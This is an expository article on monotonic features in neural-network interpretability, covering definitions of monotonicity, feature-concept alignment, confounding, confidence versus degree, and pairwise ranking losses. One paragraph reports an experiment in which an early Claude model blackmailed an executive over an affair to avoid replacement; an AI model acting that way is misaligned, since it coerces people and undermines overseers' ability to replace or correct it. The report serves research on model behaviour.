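# Monotonic features: requiring a learned feature to increase with a human-interpretable concept

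## Features, concepts and why one should increase with the other

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, and then turns those numbers into an answer. Some of the numbers track properties that people also recognise in the input, such as the size of an object in a photograph or the politeness of an email. A monotonic feature is one of these numbers that rises whenever the property increases. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside trained networks, want such features because someone who knows that a number rises with size can compare two readings of it and can guess how it will change when the object grows. Some researchers train networks to have monotonic features, and others search for them in networks that weren't trained to have them.

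### Terms

A network works in layers, and the numbers a layer produces are its activations. Each layer of a language model produces one list of activations for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Each list typically has several thousand entries, according to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026).

A *feature* is a single number that a network, or a read-out attached to it, computes from an input. A *concept* is a property of inputs that people can name and judge. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define both words similarly, but they call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Presence and absence are not enough to describe concepts such as size and politeness, which vary in amount. The *degree* of a concept is how strongly it is present, not how likely it is to be present. For example,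 a classifier can assign 99% probability to a picture containing a ball whether the ball is tiny or fills the frame. The *other factors* are everything about the input that can vary while the degree stays the same.

The simplest kind of feature is a single neuron. Another is the output of a *probe*, a small model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to read a concept from the activations of a frozen network. A third is a *latent* in a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild activations using only a few of its many units, each of which is called a latent. SAEs are trained without being given concepts to find, so researchers label the latents afterwards. Peng and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which a language model compares texts on which a latent is high with texts on which it is low, proposes a concept that the high ones share, and then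 marks whether further texts contain it. These marks can confirm that a latent tends to be higher on polite texts, for example, but not that it ranks those texts correctly by how polite they are.

In a *concept bottleneck model*, people choose the concepts before training and label examples with them, and the network must make its prediction from those concepts alone.

### The ball

An example is a set of images, each showing a ball of uniform grey at the centre of a black background. The images differ only in the ball's radius, which ranges from 10 to 50 pixels, and its brightness, which ranges from 0 to 1. Size is the concept, and brightness is the other factor.

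In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) use two knobs, one for size and one for brightness, to ask when a human name can be given to a machine's feature. A person turns the size knob while watching a display of the network's features. If one number changes with the knob clearly enough, the person labels it "size".

Much earlier work took *disentanglement* to be the property that makes this possible. Features are disentangled if each depends on at most one underlying factor. For example, changing a ball's brightness while keeping its size fixed leaves the size feature unchanged. Size and brightness may still be correlated in the data. If the large balls were better lit, they will tend to be brighter, but the features can still be disentangled because that depends on how they respond when size and brightness are varied separately.

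### Why depending only on size is not enough

Suppose a feature takes the values 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 for balls of radius 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 pixels, regardless of brightness. Because brightness doesn't affect it, the feature passes the test for disentanglement perfectly. It also preserves all the information about these five sizes, since each value corresponds to exactly one radius. But as a person enlarges the ball, the value falls, rises, falls and rises again, so they can't predict what it would be at a radius of 60.

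Marconato and colleagues argue more generally that disentanglement restricts which factor a feature depends on but not the shape of the dependence. In one extreme case they name, the feature is an arbitrary shuffling of the line, as above. In the other, it gives the same value to different degrees of the concept. For example, a feature equal to the distance of the radius from 30 pixels is 20 for both the smallest ball and the largest.

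For most networks, the two failures occur together. The image changes gradually as the ball grows, and the usual layers compute continuous functions, so a feature that depends only on size is a continuous function of the radius. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function on an interval that never repeats a value must either always increase or always decrease. The scrambled feature does neither, so it must repeat values between the five radii. It passes through 2 as it falls from 3 to 1, passes through 2 again as it rises to 5, and returns to 2 at radius 40. Only a feature with sudden jumps could put the sizes out of order and still give each one a different value.

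This is a practical problem in a concept bottleneck model. In the common design that *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) describes, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the concept features, and the explanation of a decision is the list of features with their weights. A reader who sees a weight of +2 next to "size" will conclude that larger balls favour the class. With the scrambled feature, growing the ball from 10 to 20 pixels lowers the score by 4 and growing it from 20 to 30 raises it by 8, so the explanation is useless even though the weight is correct.

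Marconato and colleagues responded in 2022 by requiring both disentanglement and a monotonic map from each factor to its feature. They called this combination alignment, meaning a match between the machine's features and the user's concepts. The 2023 follow-up proved that the first half of this requirement is equivalent to disentanglement, so alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement.

The feature is required to increase with the concept, rather than equal it, because equality would need a unit of measurement that people often don't have. One feature might follow the ball's radius, another its area and a third the logarithm of its radius. All three rise together, so nobody has to decide which of them is the correct measure of size. Politeness has no agreed unit at all, but people can usually say which of two emails is more polite, and monotonicity requires only that order. Marconato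 and colleagues present it as a conservative choice that is enough to preserve the concept's meaning, and they allow that some applications can relax it. The requirement doesn't apply to concepts that have no order, such as shape, which is one of the factors in dSprites, a standard set of drawings of simple shapes.

Monotonicity also does not guarantee disentanglement. The sum of all pixel values in an image of a ball increases with the ball's radius at any fixed brightness, and with its brightness at any fixed radius. A ball of radius 30 at brightness 0.3 gives a sum of roughly 850, while a ball of radius 20 at brightness 0.9 gives about 1,130. Using the sum to measure size would therefore rank the two balls wrongly.

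Features that go up and then down turn up in working models. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in text of fixed width, for which it has to keep track of the number of characters since the last line break. With a relative of the sparse autoencoder they found ten features tied to that count. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, another at 45 to 65, and so on along the line, with two of them active at most counts. The value of one such feature leaves open whether the count is still short of the feature's peak or already past it. (They are not a pure case of the scrambled feature, because some of them split further according to the width of the line.)

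Yet a linear probe on the activations after the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The probe's output therefore rises almost in step with the count, while learned features rise and fall. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the count on a curve that twists through about six dimensions, and they warn against concluding from the probe that it uses a single line. It is unclear how common this arrangement is. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for it in three open models and four ordered quantities, including bracket depth and indentation. They found it where the model can work out the quantity from the identity of individual tokens, but found higher-dimensional or incoherent representations where the model has to combine positions or extract meaning.

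### Four relations that share a name

The literature uses "monotonic" for at least four different relations, and a result about one is easy to mistake for a result about another.

| Relation | What changes | What should rise | With the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature in concept | The degree of the concept in the input | A feature inside the network | A larger ball raises the feature |
| Output in feature | The value of a feature | The network's output | A higher feature value raises the score for "large" |
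| Output in input coordinate | One number in the input | The network's output | One brighter pixel raises the score |
| Generated image in latent variable | A number that goes into an image generator | The concept in the picture that comes out | A higher number produces a larger ball |

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of a feature that increases with a concept. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with a given emotion, averaged the model's activations over those stories, and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gives a direction for each emotion, and the feature is how far the activations lie along it. They then wrote a message in which a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the number of milligrams. According to Anthropic's summary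 of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the "afraid" feature rises and the "calm" feature falls as the dose increases to life-threatening levels. The concept can also be a plain fact about the world, such as the year Karl Popper was born. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) reports a monotonic relation between such quantities and directions in the model's activations.

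A network's output can be monotonic in a feature without the feature being monotonic in any concept. *MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) uses "monotonic features" to mean features in which the output is monotonic. It constrains the weights only from a chosen hidden layer to the output, leaving the earlier layers unconstrained. When trained to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the network learned one feature that was highest for women who had never married and lowest for married men. The output is monotonic in that feature, but the feature mixes sex and marital status and matches no single concept. The paper acknowledges that this kind of monotonicity doesn't explain the features in terms of the input. The name *MonoCon* (2025) could also mislead, because its monotonic part is a block of layers on top of an encoder, and it trains on pairs of images from the same or different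 classes, with no ordered concept.

A model's output also may not keep moving in one direction as a feature increases, even where one might expect it to. Anthropic reports an experiment in which an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive over an affair to avoid being replaced. Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" direction to the model's activations made blackmail more frequent, but adding a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

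Requiring the output to be monotonic in an input coordinate suits tables, where a column may itself be a concept, such as an applicant's income. In an image, each coordinate is one pixel, and no single pixel represents the ball's size. A function that never falls when any pixel gets brighter can only rise or stay level as the grey ball grows on the black background, because the ball turns dark pixels grey. On a white background, the growing ball darkens pixels, so the same function can only fall or stay level.

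Monotonicity can be required of the mapping from an image to a feature, or of the mapping from a latent variable to a generated image. GlanceNets contain both mappings, as separate networks with separate weights: an encoder that computes features from an image, and a decoder that generates an image from features. Training pushes the two to agree, but a decoder that draws larger balls for larger numbers does not prove that the encoder gives larger numbers to pictures of larger balls. Language models have a similar split. Researchers can use the same direction in the activations to monitor a concept or to steer the model towards it, but success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

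"Monosemantic" is easily confused with "monotonic", but it describes a unit that responds to a single concept. *MonoLoss* (2026) is a training objective that rewards SAE latents for activating on inputs with similar meanings, and it raises a score for this property in most latents. A latent that fires at full strength for every ball, whatever its radius, would be monosemantic, but its activation would not distinguish a large ball from a small one.

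Suppose someone shows that a feature inside a network rises with size. The sum of the pixel values also rises with size, but it tracks brightness just as closely. The probe for character count comes close to passing the same test for the count, even though the model's learned features for the count rise and fall. It is therefore unclear what we learn about a model from finding that a feature rises with a concept.

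## Definitions of monotonicity, from weak to strong

The sum of the pixel values rises when a ball grows at a fixed brightness, but it can be lower for a large, dim ball than for a small, bright one. Whether it counts as monotonic in size depends on the definition. A feature's value depends only on the image, so the feature can be written as f(c, s), where c is the degree of the concept and s stands for the other factors that determine the image. For the ball, c is the radius and s is the brightness.

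### Three definitions

*Average monotonicity* means that the feature's mean rises with the degree. If c₁ < c₂, then

E[f(c₁, s)] < E[f(c₂, s)],

where E is the average over s, with the same distribution of s on both sides.

*All-else-equal monotonicity* means that the feature rises whenever the degree rises and the other factors stay fixed. If c₁ < c₂, then for every s

f(c₁, s) < f(c₂, s).

*Ordering across all pairs* means that any input with more of the concept gets a higher value, whatever else differs. If c₁ < c₂, then for every s₁ and s₂

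f(c₁, s₁) < f(c₂, s₂).

Ordering across all pairs implies all-else-equal monotonicity, because it covers the pairs with s₁ = s₂. All-else-equal monotonicity implies average monotonicity, because a feature that rises at every value of s also rises when averaged over s. Neither implication holds in reverse.

The sum of the pixel values rises only on average with the ball's radius when the background is dark grey, with brightness 0.2. Each pixel that the growing ball covers changes from 0.2 to the ball's brightness. If the ball's brightness is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average gain is 0.3 per pixel, so the mean of the sum rises with the radius. But if the ball's brightness is 0.1, the sum falls as the ball grows, because the ball is darker than the background.

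A feature's average can rise even when the feature falls on most inputs. For example, if making an email more polite lowers the feature by 1 for nine emails out of ten and raises it by 20 for the tenth, the average change is +1.1.

On the black background, the sum rises with the radius at every brightness above 0, so it meets the all-else-equal definition. But it doesn't order all pairs correctly, because a difference in brightness can outweigh a difference in radius. A feature with this fault may still order most pairs correctly. For example, if radius and brightness vary evenly and independently over their ranges, the radius plus 20 times the brightness puts about 15% of random pairs in the wrong order, all with radii less than 20 pixels apart.

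The inequalities in the definitions are strict. An SAE latent is zero on most inputs, so it might stay at zero for every ball with a radius below 25 pixels and rise only above that. It would then give the same value to balls of radius 10 and 20, so it would meet only the weaker requirement that the feature never falls as the concept increases.

### Averages over collected data

The definition of average monotonicity uses the same distribution of s at every degree. Setting the ball's size by hand, without changing the lighting, gives this kind of average. Marconato and colleagues write it as E[f | do(c)], in notation from causal inference, where "do" means that someone sets the concept to the value c regardless of what would normally determine it. An average over collected data, E[f | c], instead covers the inputs that happen to have degree c, and their other factors may also differ from one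 degree to another.

Suppose a collector gets most of their small balls from a shop that photographs its stock under strong lamps, and most of their large balls from a shop that uses weak lamps, so 95% of the small balls look bright and 95% of the large ones look dim. The feature is again the sum of the pixel values on a black background.

| Radius | Sum at brightness 0.3 | Sum at brightness 0.9 | Average, both brightnesses equally common | Average in the collection |
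|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 377 | 1,131 | 754 | 1,093 |
| 30 pixels | 848 | 2,545 | 1,696 | 933 |

The larger ball has the higher sum at each brightness. It also has the higher average sum if someone sets the size by hand, but the lower average in the collection. This is Simpson's paradox, and the shop is the confounder because it affects both size and brightness.

Confounding can also create a trend when the feature does not depend on the concept. If the shop with strong lamps had sold the large balls instead, a feature that measured only brightness would rise with size across the collection, even though enlarging any one ball would leave the feature unchanged. A rising average in collected data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for average monotonicity under intervention.

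Ordering across all pairs avoids this problem because it requires every value at the smaller degree to lie below every value at the larger degree. The averages are then in the right order however the collector weights the inputs.

The two kinds of average agree when the other factors are independent of the concept, which is easy to arrange with computer-drawn balls but hard with text. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) test a method for extracting concepts from language models on pairs of words that should differ in only one concept, which they call highly challenging to construct. They borrowed 27 sets of pairs, mostly grammatical contrasts and translations such as "accept" and "accepts" or "ami" and "Freund", and wrote 23 more for less grammatical concepts. Their examples include "idiot" and "friend" for toxic versus polite, and "chair" and "justice" for concrete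 versus abstract. Both pairs clearly differ in much more than the named concept.

### What ordering every pair implies

Ordering across all pairs directly constrains only inputs with different degrees of the concept. But if the concept varies continuously, the ordering also forces inputs with the same degree, such as two balls of the same size, to have the same feature value.

**Theorem.** Suppose that c can take any value in an interval, that f changes continuously with c, and that every combination of c and s can occur. If f orders all pairs correctly, then f depends on c alone.

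For example, suppose a dim ball and a bright ball both have a radius of 30 pixels, and the feature is 100 for the dim ball and 110 for the bright one. If the dim ball grows by a hundredth of a pixel, its value stays near 100. The larger ball now has the lower value, which breaks the order.

**Proof.** Suppose that f does not depend on c alone. Then at some degree c₀ there are s₁ and s₂ with f(c₀, s₁) < f(c₀, s₂). Raise the degree of the first input slightly, to c > c₀, and keep s₁ fixed. By continuity, f(c, s₁) is still below f(c₀, s₂) if the increase is small enough. But the first input now has more of the concept, so correct ordering requires f(c, s₁) > f(c₀, s₂), which is a contradiction. If c₀ is the top of the interval, lower the degree of the second input instead. For c slightly below c₀, f(c, s₂) is still above f(c₀, s₁), while correct ordering requires it to be below. ∎

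The converse also holds, since any strictly increasing function of c alone orders all pairs. Under the theorem's conditions, ordering across all pairs is therefore equivalent to f(c, s) = g(c) for some strictly increasing function g. The proof uses continuity only in c, so s can be anything, including a category such as background colour.

Dropping the continuity requirement changes little. For each degree, the values of f span an interval as s varies. If f orders all pairs correctly, the intervals for different degrees don't overlap. Each interval of positive length therefore contains a rational number that lies inside no other interval. Since there are only countably many rational numbers, the other factors can affect the feature at no more than countably many degrees. A feature with a jump at 30 pixels could reveal the brightness of a ball of exactly that radius, but no feature that orders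 all pairs correctly can reveal brightness at every radius in an interval.

The condition that every combination can occur matters more. Suppose every ball with a radius above 30 pixels has brightness 0.9 and every other ball has brightness 0.3. Then the radius plus 10 times the brightness orders every pair in the data correctly by radius. But a new ball with radius 33 and brightness 0.3 would get 36, while a smaller ball with radius 28 and brightness 0.9 would get 37.

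People also can't judge arbitrarily small differences. Suppose we know only that f orders pairs correctly when their degrees differ by at least some margin m. Then f(c, s₂) < f(c + m, s₁), and subtracting f(c, s₁) from both sides gives

f(c, s₂) − f(c, s₁) < f(c + m, s₁) − f(c, s₁).

The other factors can shift the feature by nearly as much as an increase of m in the concept. For example, a feature equal to the radius plus 4 times the brightness correctly orders every pair of balls whose radii differ by 5 pixels or more, but still carries information about brightness.

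### Concepts that are only present or absent

The theorem fails completely for a concept with two values. Let c be 0 when the concept is absent and 1 when it is present, let s lie between 0 and 0.9, and let

f = c + s.

Inputs without the concept get values from 0 to 0.9, and inputs with it get values from 1 to 1.9, so every input with the concept scores higher than every input without it. But the feature also reveals s exactly. For example, a value of 1.37 can only mean that the concept is present and s is 0.37.

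The proof fails for a present-or-absent concept because such a concept has no degree slightly above 0. Ordering across all pairs then means only that some threshold on the feature's value perfectly separates examples with the concept from those without it. Within each group, the values can vary in any way as long as they stay on their side of the threshold.

Any concept with separate levels leaves the same kind of gap, and so can coarse labels for a continuous concept. Politeness may vary gradually, but if raters score emails from 1 to 5, the scores don't constrain how a feature orders two emails that both got a 3. A feature could rank every email with a 4 above every email with a 3, and rank emails with the same score by length.

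Researchers disagree about what causes concept leakage, in which a feature meant for one concept carries information about others. Some attribute it to encoding discrete concepts as continuous numbers, according to Marconato and colleagues, who argue instead that it occurs because the feature fails to separate its concept from other factors. Both explanations fit the example. The feature mixes c with s, and it can do so without misordering any pair because it can take values between 0 and 1.

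### Alignment

Marconato, Passerini and Teso's definition of alignment has a separate condition against mixing, which directly excludes f = c + s. This alignment between features and concepts is unrelated to AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

The 2022 version starts from the generative factors of an image, the underlying properties that determine what it looks like. Marconato and colleagues assume that the user understands some of these factors, such as the hair colour and nose size of a celebrity in a photograph, and use them to represent the user's concepts. They then look for maps from factors to features that preserve meaning. Copying each factor into a feature does this, as does reordering or rescaling the features. Their definition also allows any map in which each factor the user understands has one or more features that are monotonic functions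 of that factor alone. The same factors must always give the same feature values.

The 2023 version adds noise, because the same factors can produce slightly different images and an encoder can give random outputs. Marconato and colleagues write each feature as

M = μ(G, N),

where G is the factor that belongs to the feature and N is noise that is independent of everything else. They then set two conditions:

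- **D1, no mixing.** While G stays fixed, M doesn't change even if someone forcibly changes the other factors. Every factor that the user understands must also have at least one feature.
- **D2, monotonic in expectation.** The average of μ(G, N) over the noise strictly increases with G, or strictly decreases with it.

D2 allows a feature that decreases with the concept because a person can read a falling number as easily as a rising one, and multiplying the feature by −1 makes it increase.

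The argument for these conditions uses the example of knobs for size and brightness. Under D1, only the size knob moves the size feature, so the person turning it can tell what to call the feature. Under D2, the feature's value keeps moving in the same direction as they turn the knob, so they can predict what the next turn will do. This argument about what would make naming easy isn't based on an experiment with people.

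To show that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement, Marconato and colleagues measure disentanglement by fixing one factor and comparing two distributions of the feature. In the first, the other factors vary as usual, and in the second, they are set to chosen values. The feature is disentangled if the two distributions match for every choice of values, which is what D1 requires. The earlier metric they adapted compared only the means, so it would miss a feature whose mean doesn't depend on brightness but whose spread grows with it.

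The scrambled feature satisfies D1 and violates D2, which supports their claim that alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement. But the extra strength depends on the number of degrees. If a concept has two degrees, there is only one comparison, so D2 requires only that the two averages differ. The direction of change can reverse only if there are at least three degrees.

Without noise, a feature that satisfies D1 and D2 is a strictly monotonic function of c alone. For a continuous concept, the theorem shows that ordering across all pairs is equivalent to this, apart from the choice of direction. With noise, an aligned feature can order some pairs incorrectly. For example, a feature equal to the radius plus a random error of up to 5 pixels either way is aligned, but it can rank a ball of radius 28 above one of radius 30.

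| Feature | Rises on average | Rises all else equal | Orders all pairs | Aligned (D1 and D2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled values 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 | No | No | No | No (fails D2) |
| Pixel sum, dark grey background | Yes | No | No | No (fails D1) |
| Pixel sum, black background | Yes | Yes | No | No (fails D1) |
| c + s, with c equal to 0 or 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (fails D1) |
| Radius plus independent noise | Yes | Not on every reading | No | Yes |
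| Area of the ball | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a feature passes D1 also depends on which factors the researcher lists. Suppose the angle of the lamp affects the feature and varies independently of everything else, but the researcher hasn't listed it. Its effect then looks like noise, and the feature passes D1, though it would fail if the angle were listed.

### Concepts without a single order

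The definitions all assume that the concept's values have an order, so that c₁ < c₂ is meaningful. Categories such as shape or the language of a text have no inherent order, and numbering them doesn't help because the numbers are arbitrary. For example, a feature that gives circles 5, squares 2 and triangles 9 is monotonic if the shapes are numbered in the order square, circle, triangle. Any three distinct values would be monotonic under some numbering.

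The usual solution is to have one feature per category. Marconato and colleagues cover this with a block-wise version of alignment, in which a group of features represents a group of factors and mixing is allowed only within groups. Within a group, they replace monotonicity with two requirements: the factors must be recoverable from the average feature values, and a person must be able to anticipate how the features will change. Rotating the coordinates of an object's position would meet both requirements, while a more complicated distortion of the plane might be reversible but too hard to follow. They concede that the second requirement depends on the person, and suggest testing it with user studies. Having one feature per category also brings back the problem with f = c + s, since each feature now encodes a concept that is only present or absent.

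Hue and weekday have a different problem because they are circular. A feature that rose from each day to the next would have to be higher on returning to Monday than it was at Monday to begin with. A continuous feature of hue can't give every hue a different value. Consider the difference between the feature's value at a hue and its value at the opposite hue. If this difference is positive at red, it is negative at cyan, so it must be zero at some hue in between, and that hue has the same value as its opposite. Monotonicity is possible only on part of the circle, such as from red to yellow, or with a jump somewhere, as when we number the days from 1 to 7.

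In an informal, tentative note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah describes how a network could represent such concepts with features of more than one dimension. The possible values form a curve or surface in activation space. Moving along it changes the meaning, and scaling a point up or down changes the intensity. Colour is similar, with hue as the angle on the wheel and saturation as the distance from grey. Hue has no overall order, but saturation does, so a feature can be monotonic in saturation for any one hue. Olah suggests that if a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a continuous weekday feature rather than seven separate ones.

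For other concepts, people disagree about the order. One reader may find a formal email more polite than a warm one, while another finds it less polite. No feature can order that pair correctly for both readers. A majority vote doesn't always produce a consistent order. Suppose three readers rank emails A, B and C from most to least polite as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then two of the three readers put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. A feature that matched every majority judgement would have to be higher on A than on B, higher on B than on C, and higher on C than on A, which is impossible.

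Marconato and colleagues avoid this by defining alignment with respect to a particular person. They point out that a doctor and a patient use different concepts, and that a colour-blind person can't distinguish some images that look different to others. They also warn that labels gathered from many sources may combine several meanings of a concept and so can't guarantee alignment with any one person. Perfect alignment isn't always needed. They argue that the colour feature in a classifier that recognises ripe apples may only have to be right about the colours that appear in the classifier's explanations. By the same reasoning, a politeness feature could be monotonic only over the pairs of emails whose order people agree on. This property is weaker, and anyone who claims it should say which pairs they left out.

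A last difficulty arises when the concept affects the other factors. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a piece of metal whose colour changes with its temperature. Holding all else equal would mean heating the metal without changing its colour, which may be physically impossible. If the colour changes too, then s changes along with c, and all-else-equal monotonicity no longer guarantees a rising average. Suppose the metal's glow rises by one unit for each unit of temperature, and a feature equals the temperature minus twice the glow. The feature rises with temperature if the glow is fixed, but it falls when someone heats the metal, because the glow rises too. Marconato and colleagues resolve this by letting the colour change and requiring the temperature and colour features to change correspondingly. Politeness raises the same difficulty if more polite emails tend to be longer,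 so a researcher has to decide whether to hold length fixed.

### Degree and confidence

A feature may follow the model's confidence that a concept is present instead of the concept's degree. Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this in language models. They treat each concept as a hidden variable with a limited number of values, such as past and present tense, and assume that these variables determine the probabilities of both the text so far and the next token. Under three further conditions, a model that has learned to predict the next token has activations approximately equal to

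A · [log p(z₁ | x), …, log p(zₙ | x)] + b.

Here p(z | x) is the probability of each value of a concept z given the text x, and its logarithm is called the log-posterior. The matrix A mixes the log-posteriors, and b is a constant. Concept Component Analysis tries to undo the mixing and recover the log-posterior of each concept. For "polite", the result would be 0 if the text were certainly polite, and increasingly negative as that became less likely. It would not measure how polite the text was.

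The first condition is that the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens vary enough to span the whole activation space. The second is that the text almost determines the value of every concept. The third is that changing the next token only slightly changes what can be inferred about the concepts. Liu and colleagues consider these conditions mild but acknowledge that real data may not meet them exactly.

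Confidence is easy to mistake for degree because it often rises with it. Suppose a network counts a ball as large if its radius is over 30 pixels, and estimates the radius with an error of typical size σ. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, the log-odds that the ball is large are

(estimated radius − 30) / σ.

For equally sharp photographs, the log-odds rise with the ball's radius, so a feature that follows them passes the all-else-equal test. But the feature doesn't order all pairs by radius, because the log-odds also depend on sharpness. In a blurry photograph with σ = 10, a ball that the network estimates at 40 pixels gets log-odds of 1, or a probability of 73%. In a sharp photograph with σ = 1, a smaller ball, estimated at 32 pixels, gets log-odds of 2, or a probability of 88%.

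Splitting the concept into finer values doesn't solve this. Suppose the model has a probability for each possible size, and these probabilities form a bell curve centred on the estimate c with spread σ. The difference between the log-posteriors of two sizes k₁ and k₂, with k₁ smaller than k₂, is then

(k₂ − k₁)(c − (k₁ + k₂)/2) / σ².

It increases linearly with c, so it looks like a measure of degree, but its slope still depends on how certain the model is.

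The theorem assumes that concepts have separate values, so it doesn't prove that language models represent confidence instead of degree. Liu and colleagues treat even intensity this way. One of their concepts has only the values "mild" and "strong", as in "warm" and "hot", with no further value for "scorching". Their experiments don't settle the matter either. They trained a classifier for each concept and measured how closely the recovered features correlated with its output. On three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, the best version of their method reached average correlations of 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.76 for the best sparse autoencoder. But a classifier trained to tell "mild" from "strong" outputs a confidence score, and a feature that followed degree could also correlate with that score, because confidence and degree usually rise together.

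The same ambiguity affects the Tylenol experiment by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, in which the "afraid" feature rose with the dose. A larger dose is both more dangerous and more certain to be dangerous. Separating severity from certainty would require comparing messages from users who are sure they took a moderately dangerous dose with messages from users who can't remember whether they took a lethal one.

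## Losses that compare two inputs

A researcher can train a feature using only judgements of which of two inputs has more of the concept. The network computes the feature for both inputs, and the loss depends on the difference between the two values.

### One training step

Let A be the input with more of the concept, let B be the other input, and let d = f(A) − f(B). The pairwise logistic loss is

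log(1 + exp(−d)),

and its gradient with respect to d is

−1 / (1 + exp(d)).

The gradient is always negative, so increasing d always lowers the loss.

Suppose A is a ball of radius 30 and brightness 0.3, and B is a ball of radius 20 and brightness 0.9. The feature is w₁ times the radius, in tens of pixels, plus w₂ times the brightness. Training starts from w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2.5, so

f(A) = 0.5 × 3 + 2.5 × 0.3 = 2.25,

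f(B) = 0.5 × 2 + 2.5 × 0.9 = 3.25.

The difference d is −1. The smaller ball gets the higher value because the feature gives too much weight to brightness. The loss is 1.31, and its gradient is −0.73.

The gradient for each weight is −0.73 times the difference between the two balls in the quantity that weight multiplies. The radii differ by 1 and the brightnesses by −0.6, so the gradients are −0.73 for w₁ and 0.44 for w₂. Gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, so with a step size of 1, w₁ rises to 1.23 and w₂ falls to 2.06. The feature is now 4.31 for A and 4.32 for B, so the order is almost right. A second step raises d to 0.68.

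A deep network learns in the same way. Backpropagation computes the gradients of f(A) and f(B) with respect to each weight, subtracts the second from the first, and multiplies the difference by the gradient of the loss with respect to d.

### The hinge loss

The main alternative is the hinge loss,

max(0, m − d),

where m is a margin that the researcher chooses. The loss is zero once A's value exceeds B's by at least m.

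| d | Logistic loss | Its gradient | Hinge loss (m = 1) | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | −0.73 | 2 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The hinge loss has the same gradient for every pair that falls short of the margin and zero gradient for the rest. The logistic loss's gradient is largest in magnitude for the most badly misordered pairs and never reaches zero. The two losses have similar gradients for badly misordered pairs, because the logistic gradient approaches −1 as d becomes very negative.

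The margin has no meaning unless something limits the feature's scale. If a feature already orders every training pair correctly, multiplying it by a large enough number satisfies any margin without changing the order. The same scaling brings the logistic loss arbitrarily close to zero. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty on large weights or stop training early.

### Origins

The pairwise logistic loss comes from a model of contests that Ernst Zermelo studied in the 1920s and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, each player i has a positive strength pᵢ and beats player j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If we write each strength as pᵢ = exp(fᵢ), this probability becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = fᵢ − fⱼ. The loss is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the observed result. Chess ratings use the same formula with a different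 scale.

The original model has a separate number for each player, so it can't rate a player who has never played. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, replaced the list of numbers with a neural network that computes the score from a description of the item. They called the method RankNet and used it to rank search results, with data from 17,004 queries. They also allowed the label to be a probability instead of a definite winner. If A and B are labeled equally good, for example, the loss is lowest at d = 0. Adding ties to the training data made little difference in their tests.

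RankNet's accuracy depended heavily on the ranking it had to learn. In one test on artificial data, Burges and colleagues used a small random network to define the correct ranking. A two-layer network trained on 12,500 examples ordered 97.7% of new pairs correctly. When a random polynomial defined the ranking instead, the figure was 69.3%.

Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Relative Attributes*, applied the idea to image properties that people can name, such as how much a person is smiling or how natural a scene looks. They learned one ranking function for each property, using a squared hinge loss with a margin of 1 and a penalty on the size of the weights. When two images showed a property to a similar degree, they penalised any difference between the function's values for those images. In their experiments, the ranking functions captured relative strength better than the scores of classifiers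 trained only to detect whether a property was present.

Their functions were weighted sums of predefined image descriptors. *Deep Relative Attributes* (2015) instead used RankNet's loss to train a deep network. It argued against a squared loss on the difference d, because that would force d to a specific value and penalise the network for separating two images by more. *Compare and Contrast* (2018) described two families of rankers, one using a margin and the other using deep networks with RankNet's loss. *Relative Attribute Classification with Deep Rank SVM* (2020) combined the two by training a deep network with a margin-based loss.

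### What comparisons can identify

If the labels are never wrong, they determine the feature only up to a strictly increasing transformation, even if people compare every possible pair. When f orders every pair correctly, so does g(f) for any strictly increasing function g, just as the area of a ball gives the same order as its radius. The network's architecture, the weight penalty and the length of training determine which of these functions the network learns. If the feature has values 1, 2 and 5 for three balls, we can't conclude that the second and third differ more in size than the first and second.

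Labels with errors can provide more information than labels without them, because people confuse close pairs more often than distant ones. Suppose raters say that A has more of the concept with probability p. The average loss for this pair is

p log(1 + exp(−d)) + (1 − p) log(1 + exp(d)).

Its derivative with respect to d is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) − p, which is zero when

d = log(p / (1 − p)).

If the raters' errors follow the logistic model, then p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c_A − c_B))), where c_A and c_B are the degrees of the concept in A and B. Substituting this into the previous equation gives d = c_A − c_B. A feature that minimises the average loss over all pairs therefore equals the degree of the concept plus a constant. The constant remains unknown because adding the same number to every value leaves the differences unchanged.

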